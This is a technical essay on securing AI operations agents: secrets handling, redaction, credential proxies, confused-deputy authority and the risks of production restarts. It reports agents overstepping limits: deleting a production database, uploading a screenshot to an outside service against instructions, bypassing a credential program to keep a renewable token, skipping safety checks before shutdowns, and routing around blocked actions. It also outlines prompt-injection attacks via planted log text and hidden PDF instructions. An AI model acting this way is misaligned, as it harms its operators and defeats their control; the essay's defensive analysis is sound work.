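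Others blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". His description fits the known facts, but it doesn't clear PocketOS. An agent that can read every file on a developer's computer can use every valid secret in those files, whether or not anyone intended it to. Darren Guccione, whose company Keeper Security sells password management, likewise told ITPro that this was an access control failure. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute here.

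Hiding secrets would not prevent every deletion of this kind. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The customer said the agent then deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. Nobody has independently confirmed the report. If it is accurate, the agent didn't need to find a secret, because Railway had already given it the power to delete.

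### Secrets outside the vault

Many companies keep their secrets in a vault, a protected store that releases a value only to approved people and programs. Denying an agent access to the vault is straightforward, but it doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. PocketOS's token, for example, was in an ordinary file.

Such copies are common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. Its count also depends on its own detectors, and it added 105 of them that year. Public commits, which are saved changes to code, grew faster, by about 43%, so by these figures the number of leaked secrets per commit fell by roughly 6%.

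The findings about private systems matter more for operations agents, which mostly read their own company's data. GitGuardian found that private code repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. About 28% of the incidents it studied began outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Operations agents often read those tools to find out what people have already tried. If an engineer once pasted a database password into an incident ticket, an agent may find it while looking for similar incidents.

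GitGuardian also examined data from an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, in which malicious software packages searched for secrets on the computers that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. These machines aren't a random sample, and 59% were servers that build and test code, not developers' own computers. But the result suggests that deleting one copy of a token will often leave others for an agent to find.

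The files that connect agents to their tools can contain secrets too. GitGuardian (2026) found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking AI models to outside software. GitGuardian partly blames documentation that tells users to put credentials directly in those files.

GitGuardian's best-known finding about AI is less reliable. The company reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, about twice the usual rate. But a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, and the monthly figures in the same report peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human programmers. The report therefore gives little reason to think that current coding agents leak secrets more often than people do.

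### A secret saved to memory

In August 2026, Microsoft described several mistakes that Azure SRE Agent had made, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the agent was conducting an investigation when it found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.

The note made matters worse, though it looks responsible, because it left a working credential in the memory. The credential had entered the model's context, the text a model uses to produce an answer. From there it spread to the investigation notes, the memory and the sub-agents, which handle parts of a task. Microsoft pointed out that nobody's credential rotation plan included the investigation summary or the memory store.

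If the customer withdraws the old credential, every copy stops working, including those nobody knows about. But the customer may see no reason to withdraw it. A team that finds a password in public code will usually replace it, but a team that doesn't know about a copy in an agent's memory will probably wait for the next scheduled rotation, if there is one. Teams often fail to act even on leaks that someone has detected. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

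An agent that reads a secret may also expose it to more people. Companies often share one operations agent among many employees, some of whom are allowed only to read its findings while others can change production. If a shop's agent finds the payment system's password while helping an administrator and saves it to shared memory, it might repeat the password to a junior employee who asks about payments the following week. That employee, and anyone else who could read the chat, would then have access that no administrator had approved.

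Telling the agent never to save secrets helps only if it recognises every secret and follows the instruction every time. Even then, the agent has to read a value before it can decide not to save it, so the instruction applies too late. In Microsoft's case, the agent had evidently recognised the credential as sensitive, since it wrote a warning about using it.

### A screenshot sent to an outside service

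Microsoft's agent also uploaded a screenshot from an alert to a free third-party text-recognition service on the public internet. Microsoft had asked it to interpret the screenshot, but the agent had no tool for viewing images, so it used the service and read the text that came back. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's instructions prohibited it.

The screenshot was a test image, so Microsoft didn't report any loss of customer data. A real screenshot of a monitoring page could easily show customers' names, internal addresses or an access token in the browser's address bar. The service could have kept a copy that Microsoft had no way to delete. The agent uploaded the image because that was an efficient way to finish its task.

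An attacker could deliberately get an agent to leak a secret by planting text in a log. The text might say that the support team needs a list of the service's settings, and give a web address where the agent should send them. If the settings include a database password, the agent sends that too. The attack requires an agent that reads text from outsiders, can obtain the secret and can send data out. Operations agents can hardly avoid reading outside text, so companies have to restrict what else the agents can read and where they can send data.

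Restricting where the agent can send data helps, and Microsoft now blocks all outgoing connections from the agent's workspace except those it has approved. But the agent needs some connections to do its job, and an attacker may be able to use those. For example, an agent that has to reach GitHub to read the company's code might also be able to post a password on a public GitHub page. Keeping the password from the agent prevents this kind of leak.

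Information Age reported on a February 2026 preprint in which researchers from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and other universities gave agents access to files, email and other online accounts. Some of the agents disclosed sensitive information, but the article gives no figure for how often this happened.

Stolen secrets are also worth money. In October 2026, an intruder at Railway decrypted stored values, which can include passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, believe the intruder wanted credentials for AI services to sell. The intruder broke in without tricking an operations agent, but an agent that can read such values would give attackers another way to get them.

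### Redaction and what it misses

Redaction means removing secrets from a tool's output before the model sees it. In the shop's case, the agent might ask for checkout's settings. The tool returns the number of database connections, the database's address and the password. A filter replaces the password with a marker such as "removed" and passes on the rest. The agent can still see that the service has 5 connections instead of 50 and that a password is present.

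The filter has to run before the text reaches the model, and the agent must not be able to switch it off. If the filter cleaned only the final summary, the password could still enter memory or reach a sub-agent. Microsoft wrote in August that it was testing this kind of filter internally. It has not published figures on how many secrets the filter catches.

Filters find some secrets by their format. Many companies issue keys with a recognisable beginning or a fixed length, which filters can spot almost anywhere. A database password that an engineer made up has no such format. A filter may catch it after a label such as "password=", but not in a chat message that describes it as the office dog's name followed by 2019.

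In 2025, detectors for particular services found 55.4% of the secrets GitGuardian counted. The other 44.6% required generic detection, which relies on clues such as the surrounding text, so a filter that checked only for the formats of particular services would have missed them. The true share of such secrets may be higher, because the count leaves out any that GitGuardian's own detectors missed.

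A filter can miss keys from a new service until someone adds their format. GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and cites them as an example of protection lagging behind new providers. A filter can also miss a key in a known format if a program has encoded it or split it across two lines, and a text-only filter will miss a password in a screenshot.

A stricter filter catches more secrets but also removes more harmless text. Agents often need random-looking strings, such as the identifier that connects one customer's request across several services. Without it, an agent may be unable to follow a failed order from checkout to the database. Testing whether each suspicious string works as a credential isn't a general solution, because providers offer no way to validate about 46% of critical secrets, according to GitGuardian.

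Even a good filter will let some secrets through if it handles enough data. If the shop's agent encounters 200 secrets a month in logs, tickets and settings, and the filter catches 95% of them, ten will still reach the model. Redaction is therefore most useful for secrets that turn up unexpectedly. For secrets it knows about, the company can deny the agent access or use a credential proxy, which lets the agent use a credential without seeing it.

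### Diagnosing a fault without the value

When a fault may involve a secret, an agent can usually diagnose it from metadata, which here means facts about the secret other than its value. For example, if checkout can't log in to its database, the agent can usually find the fault without reading the password.

| Metadata | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether the secret exists | The new release expects a password that nobody created in production |
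| Version | The database has moved to version 7 of the password, but checkout still uses version 6 |
| Expiry date | The token expired two minutes before the first error |
| Last use | No program has used the new key since the release, so checkout may be looking for it under the wrong name |

Seeing the value would add little in any of these cases. The agent can't tell from a string of random characters whether a password has expired or which version it is. In the PocketOS incident, an agent with only metadata might have been able to report which credential didn't match and leave the repair to a person.

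Some systems make it easy to share a secret's metadata without its value. In AWS Secrets Manager, reading the value requires the `GetSecretValue` permission, while a separate permission, `DescribeSecret`, gives access to details such as the secret's versions and the date it was last used. AWS recommends restricting `GetSecretValue` to authorised identities and separating the job of managing secrets from that of reading them. An agent could therefore be given `DescribeSecret` without `GetSecretValue`.

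In Kubernetes, an agent with permission to list Secrets can also read their contents. A team can work around that with a small program that reads the Secrets and gives the agent only their names, versions and dates. The program's access is dangerous, so it needs protection. But it does one fixed job and doesn't follow instructions in logs, so an attacker can't redirect it by planting text there.

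Metadata doesn't reveal every fault. Someone may have pasted the staging password into production or copied an extra space at the end. The secret exists, has the right version and hasn't expired, but it doesn't work. A separate program can try to log in with it and tell the agent only whether the attempt succeeded. A failed login shows that the password is wrong but not why, so a person may have to look at the value to find the stray space.

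The main drawback of the restriction is having to wait for that person. If the shop's checkout can't reach its database at all and the engineer takes ten minutes to open the vault, about 18,000 requests fail at the usual rate of 30 a second. An agent that could read the password might notice the space within seconds. A company that often has this problem can reduce the delay by automatically checking for stray spaces whenever someone saves a secret, which doesn't require an AI agent.

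## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

An operations agent that may not read secrets still has to log in to the systems it works on. The online shop's agent, for example, needs a credential to query telemetry, fetch code or roll back a release. The company can make that credential expire quickly and tie it to the agent's identity. It can also keep the credential out of the agent's reach and have another program attach it to each request. These measures limit what a thief can do, but they do much less to stop an agent from using valid access to do the wrong thing or to act for the wrong person.

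### Static keys, short-lived tokens and borrowed permissions

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to paste an API key into its settings. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why this is risky. A static key doesn't prove who is using it, usually gives access to the whole service, and works until somebody revokes it.

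An agent whose identity is issued short-lived tokens doesn't need a stored key. On Azure this is called a managed identity. Azure manages the underlying credential and gives the agent's program a token that expires. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, a new agent's identity has no permissions until the customer assigns it resources. Workload identity federation, which Microsoft uses to connect its agent to AWS and Google Cloud, works between companies. One cloud signs a statement that identifies the program, and the other checks the signature and issues its own short-lived token. Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* describes a version AWS added for reaching services outside AWS.

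The token still arrives in the agent's working environment, where the agent and any program it starts can usually read it. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. NIST recommends a stricter kind that works only if the sender also proves possession of a private key. Someone who copies one of these from a log cannot use it without the key. A malicious program running beside the agent may still be able to use the token, because it can often use the private key too.

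An agent can also temporarily use a person's permissions. Suppose the shop gives its Azure agent the "Reader" level and an engineer asks it to add servers to checkout. The agent can't do that under its own identity, so it asks an administrator to authorise the operation, uses the administrator's permissions once and then goes back to its own. This limits the agent's everyday access, but the administrator's permissions may be among the widest in the company.

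A coding agent that runs under its developer's login uses the developer's permissions without requesting them. NIST objects that the agent impersonates the developer, so the company may not be able to tell whether the developer or the agent deleted a file.

### An agent that replaced its own expired token

Short-lived tokens didn't contain Azure SRE Agent in one of Microsoft's early tests. The agent was preparing a code change for GitHub when its token expired. Microsoft reports that the agent asked a researcher to complete a login, obtained a new token that way, and saved it for later use along with the means of renewing it.

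The old token had expired as intended. But the agent had bypassed the separate program that was supposed to fetch its credentials and decide what each one allowed, and had turned short-lived access into access it could renew. No attacker was involved, and the agent was only trying to finish its task.

An agent that can't read a credential may still be able to ask a person for one. The Model Context Protocol has a feature that lets agents request more information from users, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to request a password. The protocol's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information. But an on-call engineer who sees a login prompt from the company's own agent during an outage will probably complete it.

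Microsoft traced the incident to its software layout, which it had adopted from coding assistants. The agent's tools, the code it wrote, its credentials and the program supervising it were all on one machine. The agent could inspect the supervising program, and could in principle have changed it or shut it down.

Microsoft therefore split the system in two. The model's reasoning and the supervising program now run in one place, while the tools and the code the model writes run in a small virtual machine used only by that agent. The agent can install packages and start programs there as it likes, but it can't read or alter the software that issues credentials, because that software runs outside the virtual machine.

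The tools inside the virtual machine still had to log in to outside services, but every script and package on the machine could have read any credential placed there. Microsoft therefore used a credential proxy.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the shop's agent is trying to restore the limit of 50 database connections. It writes the correction and has to send it to checkout's GitHub repository as a new branch for engineers to review. It runs git, the standard program for this, inside its virtual machine.

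Microsoft left git and the other tools unchanged, so git requests authentication in the usual way. It receives an opaque handle instead of a token. The handle is a string that stands for a credential but doesn't contain one. Git sends the handle in its request, which reaches the proxy outside the virtual machine. The proxy then compares the handle with the request.

| The proxy checks | What this prevents |
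|---|---|
| Call: the handle belongs to the tool call now running | A script that starts later in the session can't use a handle left over from this one |
| Destination: the request goes to the approved repository | The agent can't use the login to post the shop's code in another repository or on a public GitHub page |
| Scope: the request asks for the approved operation | Permission to send one branch doesn't become permission to administer the repository |
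| Single use: nobody has used the handle before | A program that copies the handle can't send the request again |

If the request passes all four checks, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request. GitHub processes it as an ordinary login and accepts the branch. Git receives GitHub's reply, but the credential never enters the virtual machine or the model's context.

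Unlike a list of approved websites, the destination check can distinguish the shop's repository from an attacker's when both are on GitHub.

The proxy's side of the system now also replaces expired credentials, outside the virtual machine, so the agent doesn't have to. However, the proxy protects only the credentials that the agent logs in with. If GitHub's reply includes a file containing a password, redaction is needed to keep that password from the model.

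Microsoft is describing its own product here, and it gives no figures for how many requests the proxy refuses or how much delay it adds. The basic argument holds without them, since a program can't leak a value it never receives. It is harder to judge from the description alone how well the checks work in practice.

### What a thief could do with each credential

Suppose that, at a random moment, a malicious package on the agent's machine steals whatever credential it finds, and nobody notices. The shop replaces its static keys every 90 days, and its tokens last an hour. The agent's own role can change only checkout, while the static key and the administrator's permissions cover the whole cloud account.

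| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | Change or delete anything in the account | 45 days |
| Token for the agent's own identity | Change checkout | 30 minutes |
| Token with the administrator's permissions | Change or delete anything in the account | 30 minutes |
| Opaque handle | Nothing from outside; from the agent's machine, at most the one approved request | Until the tool call ends |

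Going from 45 days to 30 minutes cuts the exposure by a factor of 2,160. This helps a lot against a thief who wants to copy each day's new orders for weeks, but much less against one who wants to destroy things. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and at that speed a thief with the administrator's token could make 200 deletions in half an hour. Limiting a token's scope protects better against destruction, because the agent's own token lasts just as long but can harm only checkout.

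The table also makes short-lived tokens look safer than they are in one respect, because a malicious package that stays on the machine can steal a new token every hour. A short lifetime mainly helps with copies that end up somewhere else, such as a log or a chat message. The 45-day figure may also be too low, since many companies leave leaked keys working for years.

AWS warns that an agent with access to too few resources may miss a cause that lies outside them. If the shop's agent had been able to see only checkout, it couldn't have found that the database was nearly idle. The shop can largely avoid this problem by giving the agent broad read access but letting it change very little.

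A role's name doesn't reliably indicate how much access it gives. An agent given Azure's "Reader" level can also close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription (the unit that holds its Azure resources), because Microsoft always adds a role that allows this.

### The confused deputy

Protecting the credential doesn't determine who may use it. Suppose the agent can change the shop's checkout service, but a junior employee can only view the service's dashboards. The employee asks the agent to cut checkout from ten servers to two to save money, and it does. The control plane allows the change because it checks the agent's permissions, not the employee's.

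The confused deputy problem occurs when someone with few rights gets a program with more rights to act for them. It can happen without a stolen credential or bad intent. It is a particular risk for operations agents because a whole team often shares one.

Checking the agent's permissions isn't enough, as Azure's documented procedure shows. Azure SRE Agent first checks whether its own identity has the necessary role, and asks for a person's permissions only if it doesn't. If the shop had given the agent the wider "Privileged" level, the junior employee's request would pass that check. Something else would have to stop it, such as an approval gate or a limit on what each user may ask for.

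The borrowing can also be indirect. The junior employee might tell the agent that checkout needs only two servers at night, and the agent might save this to its shared memory. If an administrator asks the agent to reduce costs a month later, it could act on the saved advice with the administrator's authority.

Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. In other words, the agent may do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do:

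permitted actions = caller's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

If the employee may only view checkout, an agent acting for them may only view it too, even if the agent's own permissions include restarting and scaling it. If an administrator may do all of that and also delete checkout, the same agent may view, restart and scale it, but not delete it, because its own permissions don't include deletion. The same rule applies when an agent hands work to a sub-agent, so each handoff can reduce authority but not add to it. According to NIST, a proposed standard called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry this information from one step to the next.

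Microsoft applies the rule before the model starts working on a request. The caller's role determines which tools the agent has, which memory it can see or change, and which credentials the proxy may use. The junior employee's session has no tool for changing the number of servers, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the request is.

In August 2026, AWS described a different method, in which the systems that hold the data control access to it. In the example reported in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026), sales and finance staff share an agent. Each employee's login token names their department, and the agent's requests include that information, so the customer database returns only the records that the department may see. AWS notes that its control for document collections is weaker because it filters the results in the application, and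 recommends separate collections where strict separation is required. According to AWS guidance, an agent can pass on the user's details this way without holding the user's credentials.

The rule is hardest to apply when an alert starts the investigation, because nobody has made a request and there are no caller's permissions to narrow. The agent's own role is then the only limit, unless the team decides in advance which actions an alert may trigger. An Azure agent at the Reader level has to ask an administrator before it can fix anything, which is safe but may mean waking the administrator at night.

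### AWS IAM for Agents and NIST's work

AWS IAM for Agents has offered separate identities for agents since December 2026. According to inside-it.ch's launch report, *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, these are meant to replace borrowed permissions, such as those of a human employee. They also let a company divide access among sub-agents. If the shop's agent sends one sub-agent to read logs and another to carry out a rollback, the log reader needs no permission to change anything. This is useful because the log reader is most exposed to planted text.

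More identities also mean more accounts to manage. ITPro cites a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in non-human identities. If nobody removes an agent's identity after the agent is retired, an attacker could use it to get in. A verifiable identity shows which agent is making a request, but it doesn't by itself stop that agent from reading the credential, so a company might want a proxy as well.

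NIST is trying to work out good practice across products. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project on the subject and asked for comments, receiving more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse by people and software.

In October, Booth (2026) and three co-authors published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. To stop a confused deputy, NIST wants systems to combine explicit delegation, least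 privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

NIST admits that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. It is taking comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The principles are a sensible checklist for buyers, but they aren't evidence that any product meets them.

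### Valid credentials and wrong actions

In another of Microsoft's incidents, the agent was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent shut the machine down anyway, based on its memory of a similar case that had been safe. A credential proxy would not have blocked the shutdown, because the agent had every permission it needed.

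The same goes for the shop's agent if it sends GitHub a branch that sets the connection limit to 5 again. The call, destination and operation are all correct and the handle is fresh, but the proxy has no information about how many connections checkout needs.

An attacker can exploit this without stealing a credential. SC Media's commentary *After the identity fix* describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent then uses narrow, short-lived credentials to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset. Limiting the agent to the user's permissions wouldn't prevent this if the user is allowed to edit customer records, but limiting it to the permissions the task needs would, because summarising a PDF doesn't require changing anything. AWS similarly narrows its agent's permissions to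 an approved action.

The proxy's scope check is also limited by how well the proxy can interpret each request. A branch being pushed to GitHub is easy to recognise. Checking is harder when the same type of request can be harmless or destructive depending on its contents, like the AWS template update that deletes a database if the new template leaves it out.

The proxy also doesn't help with actions that go around it. Microsoft found that when an action was blocked in one tool, its agent could still reach it through another channel that skipped the check. It also found that an outside tool could quietly start doing more after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps but expects to find more.

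Finally, the proxy needs at least as much protection as a vault, because it can obtain working credentials for everything the agent uses. An intruder who took over the proxy would gain more than one who took over the agent's virtual machine.

The proxy can also fail. One that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and some of those minutes may fall during an outage elsewhere, especially if the same network fault causes both. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, on the blog of the authorisation company Permit.io, gives two options for when a system that enforces access rules becomes unavailable: block everything and halt important work, or let requests through and accept the risk. For a credential proxy, letting requests through would mean handing the agent real credentials, which defeats the proxy's purpose. The shop would do better to let the agent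 stop working and give its engineers a way to log in that doesn't depend on the proxy.

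## Why production restarts are restricted

An agent with valid credentials can still get a restart badly wrong, and the SREGym tests showed that agents restart things often. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to Azure SRE Agent, classes the command that restarts a web application as a write command. In "Review" mode, the agent needs a person's approval before it runs a write command.

A restart normally leaves stored data alone, but it still requires approval because it temporarily reduces the service's capacity and erases whatever the program held in memory. The program might also fail to start again.

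### What happens during a restart

The online shop runs checkout as ten identical copies, called replicas. A load balancer spreads customers' requests among them. A careful restart of one replica has five steps:

1. The load balancer stops sending new requests to the replica, which finishes the ones it has. Engineers call this draining.
2. The platform asks the program to exit. If it is still running after a grace period, 30 seconds by default in Kubernetes, the platform kills it.
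3. A new process starts, reads its settings and secrets, and logs in to the database.
4. The process loads the data it needs, including its cache, a store of frequently used data that saves it from asking the database each time.
5. The replica passes a health check, and the load balancer sends it requests again.

A small web server can finish its current requests and restart in seconds. A database may need many minutes, because it has to catch up on the changes it missed. If an agent kills the process without letting it finish its current requests, they all fail.

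### What a restart cures and what it hides

Restarts work well on faults that build up inside a running program. In a memory leak, the program keeps reserving memory without releasing it, until it slows down or crashes. A restart frees all of that memory. A process can also get stuck because two of its parts are each waiting for the other, and a restart breaks the deadlock. In both cases the defect stays in the code, but engineers can fix it later.

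In an example from Microsoft's guide, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory use at 94% and rising since 1:30, sees no recent release, and recalls that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It proposes another restart. An engineer approves it, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident resolved.

The restart is sensible here because it may prevent a crash. But memory use falls after almost any restart, and if it had climbed from about 42% the first time, it would be back at 94% shortly after six.

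A restart does not fix a problem whose cause is outside the process. When the shop's faulty release cut checkout to 5 database connections, every new process would have read the same wrong setting. Restarting checkout would have discarded the waiting requests, so response times would have looked normal for a few seconds, and an agent that checked then would have reported success. A minute later, new requests would again have been waiting 12 seconds.

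Restarting overloaded servers may only cause more crashes. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Each restarted server receives too many requests and fails almost immediately. Reducing traffic to 9,000 doesn't help, because too few servers are up at any one time to handle it. If only 10% are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover.

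### What a restart can destroy or interrupt

The memory of a faulty process is often the best evidence of what went wrong, such as which data filled it or which parts of the program were waiting for each other. Engineers can save this memory as a dump before the restart, but that takes time and may freeze the program until the dump is finished. The dump also has to be saved outside the replica, because a file inside it may be deleted with it. Since a process's memory usually contains passwords and customer data, the agent shouldn't be able to read the dump. A separate program can save it where only engineers can open it.

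A restart can also interrupt work halfway. If the checkout service restarts after charging a customer's card but before recording the order, the payment has no matching order and the customer may pay again. Draining protects short requests like this one. It is less useful for a job that has been running for four hours, because few platforms will wait that long.

When a cache is empty, the database has to handle the requests the cache would have answered. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000. If a restart empties the cache, up to 3,000 requests a second reach the database, ten times what it can handle.

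Huang and colleagues tested this with a web application, a database of 34.6 million entries and a separate cache. They deleted the most popular items from the cache and watched for an hour. At low traffic, the system recovered even when they emptied the cache. At higher traffic, losing only part of the cache kept the system down for the whole hour. The overloaded database answered after the application had stopped waiting, so the application never cached the answers, and the next request for the same item went to the database again.

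Many replicated databases accept a change only when a majority of replicas, called a quorum, has stored it. With three replicas, the quorum is two. If one replica has already failed and an agent restarts another, the database stops accepting changes, even if the third has spare processing power.

Even restarting servers one at a time, known as a rolling restart, can cause an outage. One outage that Huang and colleagues studied began in 2017 with a rolling restart of a database for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on missed data while new requests kept arriving. The other servers had to supply that data while doing the absent server's work. The overload sustained itself until operators turned off a feature so that the servers could rejoin.

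Finally, the program may not start again. A running process uses the settings it read when it started, perhaps months ago, so it is not affected if someone has since put a mistake in the configuration file. It can also keep using database connections it opened with an old password after an engineer has changed the password. In either case, the replica looks healthy in the telemetry until the agent restarts it. If the agent restarts all ten replicas at once, customers cannot check out.

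### How many replicas can restart at once

Capacity sets a limit that a team can calculate. Let N be the number of equal replicas and u their utilisation, the share of their capacity in use. The traffic then needs the full capacity of uN replicas. Restarting k of them leaves N − k to do that work:

utilisation during the restart = uN / (N − k)

To avoid overload, this has to stay below 1, which means that uN must be less than N − k. Rearranged, the condition is:

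k < N(1 − u)

On a busy sale day, checkout receives 70 requests a second, and each of its ten replicas can handle 10 a second. Here N = 10 and u = 0.7, so k must be below 3.

| Replicas restarting | Requests a second the rest can handle | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78% |
| 2 | 80 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 70 | 100% |
| 4 | 60 | 117% |

For example, if a service receives 70 requests per second and has ten servers that can each handle 10, it runs at 70% utilisation. Restarting two servers at once raises that to 87.5%. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals, average response time is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is utilisation, so responses would take 2.4 times as long on average, and customers would notice. With three restarting, utilisation reaches 100%. Because requests arrive irregularly, a queue builds up during busy moments, and the service has no spare capacity to clear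 it. With four restarting, the queue grows by 10 requests every second.

The formula assumes that the remaining replicas are healthy and share the work evenly. If one has already failed, the shop has nine replicas running at 78%, and the agent can restart only one. The agent also has to use the traffic expected during the restart, not the day's average. A replica that restarts with an empty cache may not be able to handle its full share of traffic for several minutes.

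Google's chapter describes how to plan capacity so that one group of servers can be out for maintenance when another fails. If each group can take 5,000 requests a second and the peak is 19,000, four groups would be enough to handle the load, but Google recommends about six.

### When the overload outlasts the restart

If the agent restarts four checkout replicas and they take two minutes to return, 1,200 requests pile up. With all ten running again, checkout has spare capacity for 30 requests a second and would clear the backlog in 40 seconds if customers simply waited. But browsers and apps give up after a few seconds and send the request again. This can cause a retry storm like the one in the SREGym tests, with checkout still overloaded after all ten replicas are back.

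Bronson and colleagues named this kind of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a temporary disturbance overloads a system, and a feedback loop keeps it too overloaded to complete much useful work even after the disturbance ends. Brooker (2021) considers the paper important but thinks it overstates how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already know about such problems. The name is still useful because it gives engineers one term for what they had been calling retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion.

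Huang and colleagues looked for such failures in hundreds of public incident reports. They found 21, and described another from inside Twitter. These included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their own judgement. Companies also mostly publish reports on severe incidents, so the survey is good evidence that these failures can be very damaging, but a poor guide to how often they happen.

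The same paper proves, for a simple model of load and capacity, that a disturbance can't start a metastable failure unless it is big enough to overload the system. A restart does that only if it takes down at least N(1 − u) replicas, which is the capacity limit. In this model, an agent that stays below the limit is safe only if nothing else goes wrong at the same time. When two of the ten checkout replicas are restarting, a traffic increase of 10 requests a second uses up the remaining spare capacity. About 45% of the incidents in the survey had more than one trigger.

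Retry settings determine how much traffic a system can carry and still be sure of recovering. If clients retry at most twice, one request can become at most three. Checkout can handle 100 requests a second, so it will always recover if normal traffic is below about 33 (100 ÷ 3) and overload doesn't also slow the replicas. The shop's usual 30 requests a second are just within this limit, but the 70 on a sale day are far above it. If clients can retry without limit, no level of traffic is certain to be safe.

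Huang and colleagues also caused such failures deliberately. They ran a MongoDB database on three servers and had a client send it a steady stream of requests. The client gave up on a request after 3 seconds and retried up to four times. They then briefly cut the main server's processing power.

| Requests a second | Cut in processing power | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
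| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the client was soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. Full processing power had returned after 10 seconds, but the database was still overloaded when the run ended at 500 seconds. The exact thresholds apply only to this setup, but only a small difference in conditions separated recovery from collapse. If an agent remembers a restart that went well last week, that is weak evidence that the same restart will go well today, when traffic may be slightly higher.

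Teams may be able to find these danger zones in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulations and imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose. But Bronson and colleagues wrote that systematically protecting systems against unknown failures of this type was still an open problem.

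### Restarts that ended an overload

A restart can also end a metastable failure, because it discards the backlog that keeps the system busy. In the Twitter case, a load test overwhelmed an important service. Operators reduced traffic below its pre-test level, but requests kept failing. So many requests were waiting in memory that the program spent much of its time on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory it no longer needs). The service recovered only when operators restarted it.

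A much larger example is the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began at 11:48 p.m. when a fault in automated address management made DynamoDB, a database service, unreachable. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, including EC2, which rents out virtual servers.

EC2 uses a management system that holds a lease on each physical server and renews it regularly. Without a current lease, EC2 can't start new virtual servers on that machine. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while it was down during the night. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the pattern of a metastable failure, since the system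 still made no progress after the original fault was gone.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several measures before 4:14 a.m., when they limited incoming work and began restarting selected hosts of the management system. The restarts emptied the queues, and by 5:28 the system had leases on every server in the region. Customers waited longer for normal service, partly because of the request limits and partly because of a separate backlog in network settings. EC2 recovered fully at 1:50 p.m.

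The engineers reduced the work and restarted hosts at about the same time, so the summary can't show how much each measure contributed. Doing both makes sense, though, because hosts restarted without a limit on new work could have been overloaded again. An agent that had learned only that restarting the hosts fixed the problem would have missed the need to reduce the work.

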